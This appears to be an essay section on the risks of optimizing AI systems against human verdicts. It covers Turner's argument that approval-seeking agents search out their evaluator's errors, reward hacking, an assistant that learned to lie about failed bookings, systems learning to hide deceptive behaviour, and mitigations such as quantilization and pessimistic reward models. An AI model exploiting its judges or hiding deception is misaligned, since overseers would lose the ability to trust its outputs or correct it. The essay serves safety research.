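Debate and sandwiching have improved human verdicts under some conditions, but neither has eliminated systematic errors. Designers still have to decide whether to use what a person would say as the target for a powerful optimizer, and with what precautions.

### Three senses of "meaningful"

Someone who says that "how a human would judge this" stays meaningful under strong optimization could mean any of three things:

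- there is a fact about what the person would say;
- the verdict carries information about what is good or true;
- the verdict is worth optimizing for, so that more approval means better outcomes.

In the worked example with one flawed output in 1,000, every output has a definite score, and the scores are informative about ordinary outputs. But the score is not worth maximizing over as many as 10,000 candidates, because the highest-scoring one is almost certainly flawed. The winners' scores aren't informative either, since practically all of them are 10.

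The fact that someone would give a particular answer doesn't show that their judgment is sound, since even a drugged or hypnotized person would say something. Sometimes there is no single fact about what a person would say unless the order of the questions is fixed. For example, the philosophers who judged trolley cases answered differently depending on which case came first.

Christiano's overseer, Hugh, would presumably rate any action that his agent, Arthur, might consider. Whether the rating is informative depends on what Hugh sees, and whether Arthur should maximize it depends on how hard Arthur searches.

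### The case against, premise by premise

The argument that strong optimization ruins human judgment as a target needs four premises.

1. The judge makes systematic errors.
2. The optimizer can find or build outputs that trigger them.
3. Some of these outputs are bad, yet score higher than any good output within the optimizer's reach.
4. No check that people can carry out in time removes them.

If all four are true, a system that maximizes the verdict will choose a bad output.

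Hardly anyone denies that judges make mistakes about facts. On questions of value, a person's own verdict could plausibly settle matters of taste, such as which of two songs they enjoy more. It is much less plausible that a verdict settles the matter when it changes with wording the person agrees is irrelevant.

A better reply is that the optimizer may never find the judge's errors, because its search is too small or its model of the judge is too crude. But this protection weakens as systems get better at predicting people, and being skilled at a task does not guarantee protection either. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research group FAR.AI, describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. The researchers trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, using less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train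 KataGo itself, and the opponent won 97 percent of its games.

Flawed outputs also need to outscore good ones, which a capped rating scale can prevent. Suppose the judge in the worked example could give no score above 3. About 1.8 percent of outputs would tie for the top score, and about 6 percent of those would be flawed. Choosing at random among the ties would give an average true value of about 1.49, and a longer search would not lower it. The protection fails if the system learns to produce flawed outputs more often, because they then make up more of the ties.

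Whether people can check the outputs that judges prefer depends mostly on the field. Tests catch many bad programs, and software can verify a formal proof. Debate and juries add checks in other fields, but judges can share errors that neither removes. The argument against using human judgment as the target is hardest to answer for long-term consequences and for values, where nobody has known correct answers to check against.

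### Turner's objection to aiming at evaluations

Alex Turner argues in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022) that the problem starts with the goal designers give the agent. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard.

At first the two versions of the boy behave alike. But as he gets cleverer, the boy who cares about evaluations has a reason to study his mother. Perhaps she has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly rates her son more highly when he spends time near the teacher. Eventually the boy might find a strange action for which his model of her predicts a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The boy who cares about working hard has no reason to take that action, since it involves no work.

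On this view, the agent's goal gives it a reason to search for the judge's mistakes, and making the judge wiser does not remove that reason. Turner was about 95 percent confident that nobody would train an evaluator secure against an agent of equal ability, and about 90 percent confident of the same for an evaluator somewhat smarter than the agent. He thinks approval-directed agents like Arthur should be abandoned, unless they choose from a small set of simple actions. Even an agent that writes only a few paragraphs of text has enough options that some would exploit the judge.

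Turner does not object to human feedback during training. A developer can reward an agent whenever it picks up a diamond, and the agent may come to care about diamonds without caring about the reward.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that this leaves out the difficult part, which is how the mother gets her son to value hard work. She might instead raise a boy who values challenges, takes harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Every promising plan Shah knew of, except a few that rely on objective moral truths, uses people as a source of information about what is good. Each of those plans can therefore end up selecting strongly for something slightly different from what is good.

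Shah also considered ways of choosing plans that avoid the problem. An agent could stick to plans similar to those people have already tried, which would help for a while, but people will eventually want new ones. It could choose from a safe set of plans, if someone could specify that set. Or it could search only weakly, which Shah thought amounted to not building a very capable system.

Turner answered that imperfect values are less dangerous than an imperfect evaluator. People can love their mothers without loving them in exactly the right way, but a single badly overrated plan can ruin an agent that searches all possible plans for the highest rating. Shah objected that if a developer accidentally rewards pictures of diamonds, the agent may pursue pictures as hard as it would have pursued diamonds.

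Wei Dai objected that people invent and join cults even though they don't generally set out to fool themselves. An AI as competent as a whole society might need to do as much thinking as a society does, which would give it as many chances to come across dangerous ideas. Turner accepted that an agent with good values can make serious mistakes. One of his correspondents imagined the hard-working boy reading popular neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him less distractible. Turner claims only that the boy isn't looking for such mistakes.

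That difference in motive is a good reason to keep "maximize approval" out of an agent's own goals. But designers still depend on the judge, whose errors influence which values training instils. The assistant that learned to lie about failed bookings may never have wanted good ratings, but training reinforced the lie because users rated it well.

### Limiting the pressure

If moderate selection helps and extreme selection harms, designers can try to keep selection moderate. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method for this called quantilization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with an agent that maximizes its stock market winnings even if this causes a crash.

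A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which gives the probability that some trusted source, such as a careful person, would produce each output. It ranks the outputs by score, keeps the top fraction q of the total probability, and draws one of the remaining outputs at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. It imitates the source when q = 1 and turns into a maximizer as q approaches 0.

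If the source produces an output with probability D, the quantilizer produces it with probability at most D/q. When q is 0.1, a flaw that affects one in 1,000 source outputs therefore affects at most 1 percent (0.001/0.1) of the quantilizer's choices. This limit holds however highly the judge rates the flawed outputs, even if nobody knows the flaw exists.

| Fraction kept (q) | Share of choices that are flawed | Average true value |
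|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.20 |
| 0.02 | 5% | 1.49 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.42 |
| 0.002 | 50% | −0.31 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −3.00 |

The table shows quantilization applied to the worked example. The best setting is near q = 0.02, but a designer can't calculate this without knowing how common the flaw is. From the bound, the designer can learn only how much q can multiply the flaws already in the source.

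Best-of-n selection has a similar limit, since it makes an output at most n times as common. Taking the best of 10 candidates and quantilizing at q = 0.1 therefore have the same cap of 10 times, and both choose a flawed output about 1 percent of the time. But the quantilizer's average true value is 1.20, compared with 1.05 for best-of-10. Taylor proved more generally that quantilization achieves the highest average score of any method that keeps to a given cap, a result explained in the forum post *When to use quantilization*.

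Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined when quantilization offers a guarantee about true performance. He divided performance into a part that the reward measures and a hidden part that it doesn't. If the hidden part can only do harm, and this harm averages at most k in human demonstrations, a quantilizer loses at most k/q to it. If the hidden part can help or harm without limit, only pure imitation has a guarantee. If the harm has a limit but the benefit does not, either imitation or full optimization gives a better guarantee than a mixture of the two.

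Carey then tried the method on three simple games with misleading rewards. One rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, when the real aim was to move forward without falling. Quantilizers did better than full optimizers in all three games. They did substantially better than plain imitation of human play only with the hopping robot, and only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied.

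A more basic difficulty is obtaining the trusted source. Nobody can write down the probability that a careful person would take each possible action, so developers would have to train a model to imitate that person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that this weakens the protection, because staying close to the imitator does not guarantee staying close to the person. In an unfamiliar situation, a sensible imitator is uncertain about what the person would do, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take. If it gives a disastrous action of this kind a probability of 0.001, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may take that action 1 percent of the time. More training data reduces this problem only very slowly.

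Small risks also add up over many decisions. An agent that makes 100 independent choices, each with a 1 percent chance of being flawed, has a 63 percent chance of making at least one flawed choice. If only one human output in a million solves a problem, the quantilizer will solve it often only if q is close to one in a million. At that setting, the bound does not limit the risk from a flaw that affects one output in 1,000.

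The KL penalty can tolerate large increases in rare outputs. Suppose training raises the probability of a disastrous output from one in a million to one in 100 and changes almost nothing else. The KL divergence is only about 0.08. The χ² divergence, which divides the square of each change in probability by the original probability, is about 100. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a theoretical argument for penalizing the χ² divergence, calculated over the situations a system encounters together with its actions, rather than over its actions alone. This reduced reward hacking more than the usual penalty did in four realistic settings, including RLHF.

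Designers can also soften the choice among candidates, so that higher-scoring ones are more likely to be picked but the top one isn't always chosen. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on AI models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. No single degree of softening was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the improvement modest.

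### Refreshing the feedback

All these methods treat the judge as fixed, but people can keep giving new verdicts as the system changes. In an online discussion of RLHF, one participant argued that no single reward model has to withstand unlimited optimization, because each one only needs to be right about the current system's outputs. When the system starts to exploit an error, the faulty outputs appear in the next batch that people rate, and their ratings correct the reward model. Each correction makes a little more optimization safe. The final product is the trained system, so it doesn't matter if the last reward model could still misjudge outputs that the system never writes.

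This is a good answer to the claim that a reward model needs to be right about every possible input. A second participant objected that the number of corrections needed depends on how well each one generalizes. If one example teaches the reward model to recognize a whole class of errors, a few rounds may be enough. If nearly every bad output needs its own correction, the number could grow exponentially. The first participant had pointed out that current systems seem to need manageable amounts of feedback. The second participant thought this could change once training has to teach abilities that no human has demonstrated, instead of bringing out what a model has already learned from human text.

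*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* adds that a system may find new errors faster than people can correct them. The second participant in the discussion also worried that if a system earns reward for deceptive behaviour before anyone notices, later corrections might teach it to hide the behaviour better instead of removing it.

As a remedy, that participant suggested that developers train the system for a while, collect human ratings of the result and update the reward model. They would then discard that system, return to the last saved version and repeat the training with the updated reward model, moving on only when people approved of the outcome. The version they kept would never have been rewarded for behaviour that people later rejected. But the procedure multiplies the cost of training, and it still relies on people to recognize bad behaviour when they see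 it.

### Protecting the judge

If some inputs corrupt a judge, designers can limit what the judge sees. Christiano has explored this idea alongside amplification, his proposal to build a capable system from many small human judgments. The aim, which he calls security amplification, is to make the whole system harder to corrupt than any person in it.

In amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones and passes them to assistants. Each assistant is a model trained to imitate that person, and it can break up its own question in the same way. A new model then learns to imitate the whole team's answers, and the process repeats with the new model as the assistant. Designers can protect the people and models involved from long messages built to persuade them by requiring every question and answer to be short.

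Short messages are safer because there are fewer possible ones to check. A message of 20 yes-or-no symbols has about a million possible forms. A hundred people, each checking one form a minute for eight hours a day, could check them all in about 22 days. A paragraph of ordinary text has more possible forms than there are atoms in the universe, so nobody could check them all.

The incentives also differ from those in RLHF. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates several alignment methods by how strongly they push the main system to exploit the models that help supervise it. It rates the push as strong for learned reward models and debate, but weak for this kind of amplification, because the system learns by imitation rather than by winning approval. An assistant trying to answer correctly also has reason to avoid asking its copies questions that are likely to confuse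 them.

However, one bad answer can corrupt the answers built on it. If a question is split into ten parts at each of three levels, the final answer depends on 1,000 smaller ones. If each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of being corrupted, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is. Whether that makes the final answer wrong depends on how the answers are combined. A copy of the person also shares the person's blind spots, and a model that has learned them could exploit them.

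Short messages also limit what the system can do. People often judge a text as a whole and may be unable to break that judgment into small written steps. A translator, for example, chooses a word to fit the tone of a whole page. The model that mistook an invitation to dance for a marriage proposal had a milder form of this problem. Stricter limits would block more attacks but also remove more of the context needed for a correct judgment.

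### Treating verdicts as evidence about a goal

An agent can also treat approval as evidence of what people want rather than as its goal. It then has no reason to seek a high score it knows is mistaken, but it needs some account of how and when people make mistakes.

In the worked example, the agent's choice depends heavily on how it models the judge's errors. If it assumes that all of them follow the normal distribution, it estimates an output's true value at half its score. It then values a flawed output with a score of 10 at 5 and chooses it.

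Now suppose the agent also assumes that one output in 1,000 gets a meaningless score, anywhere from −10 to 10 with equal probability. A score of 10 is almost certainly meaningless, so the agent estimates the output's value at about 0, the average for all outputs. Its highest estimate is roughly 2.3, for scores of about 5. The agent therefore avoids the flaw even though no one has described it. But if the flawed outputs scored 5 instead of 10, the same agent would seek them out.

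An agent can't determine from human verdicts alone which account of human error is right. If someone makes losing moves at chess, the moves are consistent with wanting to win but playing badly, and also with wanting to lose and playing well. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem, because the simplest combination of goals and errors need not be the true one. An agent that learns values from behaviour therefore needs some assumption about human rationality that doesn't come from that behaviour.

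One proposal for finding such an assumption sorts situations by how familiar they are. In familiar situations, the agent takes people's verdicts at face value. In moderately unfamiliar ones, people sometimes discover after careful thought that their first verdict was wrong, and the agent learns what those mistakes have in common. It then expects similar mistakes in situations too unfamiliar for people to catch them even with careful thought. The objection is that nobody can check this last step, because the agent must extend a pattern to cases without feedback, and many different patterns will fit the cases with feedback.

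Developers can use a cruder version of the idea by making a reward model err on the low side. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a language model trained against an ordinary reward model did much worse without the KL penalty. When the researchers fine-tuned the reward model to be pessimistic, the language model did better without the penalty than with it. This helps when a reward model overrates outputs unlike its training data, but it doesn't correct people's confident but wrong verdicts on outputs that look familiar.

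### Appealing to what the person would say

A designer who trusts neither people's actual verdicts nor any model of their errors can aim at idealized judgment, the verdict a person would reach with enough information and no manipulation. The best-known proposal of this kind in AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004). Under it, an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be.

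Philosophers had discussed a similar idea for years as an account of what is good for someone. Norlin (1995) summarizes it roughly as what a person would want for herself if she fully understood, both intellectually and imaginatively, her situation and the lives open to her. The view explains how people can be wrong about their own good without making that good alien to them. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, says it is undeniably appealing to link a person's good to their own motivations, since otherwise it is unclear why they should take an interest in it.

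The condition that nobody manipulates the person needs a standard for what counts as manipulation. Anyone who informs people also influences them, through the order of the facts, the choice of examples and the time spent on each. Banning false statements is not enough, because a selection of true facts can also mislead. Whether the person would approve of the influence afterwards is not a reliable test either, because a successful manipulator can arrange that approval. Defenders can reply that an incomplete standard may still be useful, since excluding clear cases such as lies, threats and drugs would improve many verdicts. This is enough for ordinary disputes between people, but it is less reassuring when a strong optimizer can search for influences that the standard leaves out.

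In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the view that people should value whatever an idealized version of them would value. He had regarded this view as his best guess about ethics, but found it troubled by circularity and indeterminacy. A person can be idealized in many ways, and the resulting versions may disagree about what matters. One version reads alone for ten years, another talks with friends, and a third first becomes much more intelligent. Asking these versions which process to trust doesn't help, because each may recommend the process that produced it.

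Carlsmith allows that strong empirical assumptions might save the view, such as the assumption that all reasonable processes of reflection reach the same conclusions. Nobody knows whether such assumptions are true. Short reflection did not remove order effects in philosophers' judgments, which gives little reason for confidence, though years of reflection might do better.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that full information may not produce a coherent point of view, and concludes that the full-information approach is unworkable. To compare two lives properly, an adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. But some lives depend on not knowing about the alternatives, as in a religious community that has little contact with the outside world. Someone who knows every other life in vivid detail cannot also know what it is like to live there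 without that knowledge. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's view that the limitations this approach removes help to shape "our capacity to value in the ways that we do".

*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) starts from choices between a secular and a religious life, or between the arts and business. Whichever life someone chooses, they will come to value some of its activities, and so become a somewhat different person. Full information would change them too, and Rosati doubts that the wishes of the changed person have authority over the person who has to choose now.

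One response is to ask what the informed self would want the actual person to do, rather than what it would want for itself. An expert cook, for example, can advise a beginner to make something simple. This deals with differences in circumstances, but the adviser may still care about different things from the person being advised. Beaulieu defends the view more directly in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*. Rosati objects that the view identifies people with their present motivations and so leaves no room to ask what kind of person to be. Beaulieu answers that those motivations include ideals about who to become, so an informed judgment can take them into account. This reply works best for someone who already has such ideals. It gives less guidance when two idealized versions of a person have different ideals and each is content with their own.

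How much these disagreements matter depends on why one idealizes people's responses. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post about Sobel's paper, quotes a passage that distinguishes two views. The first is that a person's responses under good conditions track independent facts about value. Designers would then choose the conditions that make people most accurate, as they would choose good light for judging colours, although they might not know which conditions those are. The second is that the responses make something valuable, so no further fact determines which conditions are best. According to the passage, most people who define value by idealized responses hold the second view, and they most need another reason to prefer one idealization over another.

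An AI would also have to predict the idealized verdict, since nobody can observe it. Turner's objection applies here too, because an agent that searched for the plan with the best predicted verdict would be searching for mistakes in its own prediction or in the imagined reflection. Dai replied to Turner that a careful evaluator with 5,000 years to think would spend the first 4,999 improving himself and his AI assistants before looking at the plan, and would decline to rate it if he still felt unsafe. Turner answered that unless this procedure was perfectly robust, a plan could still exploit it. But an idealized judge can at least refuse to give a rating, while the labelers must always choose one of two summaries.

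Carlsmith's more modest view is that people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and that they can decide how much authority to give to various processes of reflection. They cannot avoid that decision by trying to discover what they would have decided. On this view, a designer can still use idealization where different versions of it agree. For example, a person will judge a summary of a chapter of *Pride and Prejudice* more accurately after reading the chapter, whether they reflect alone, with friends or for ten years.
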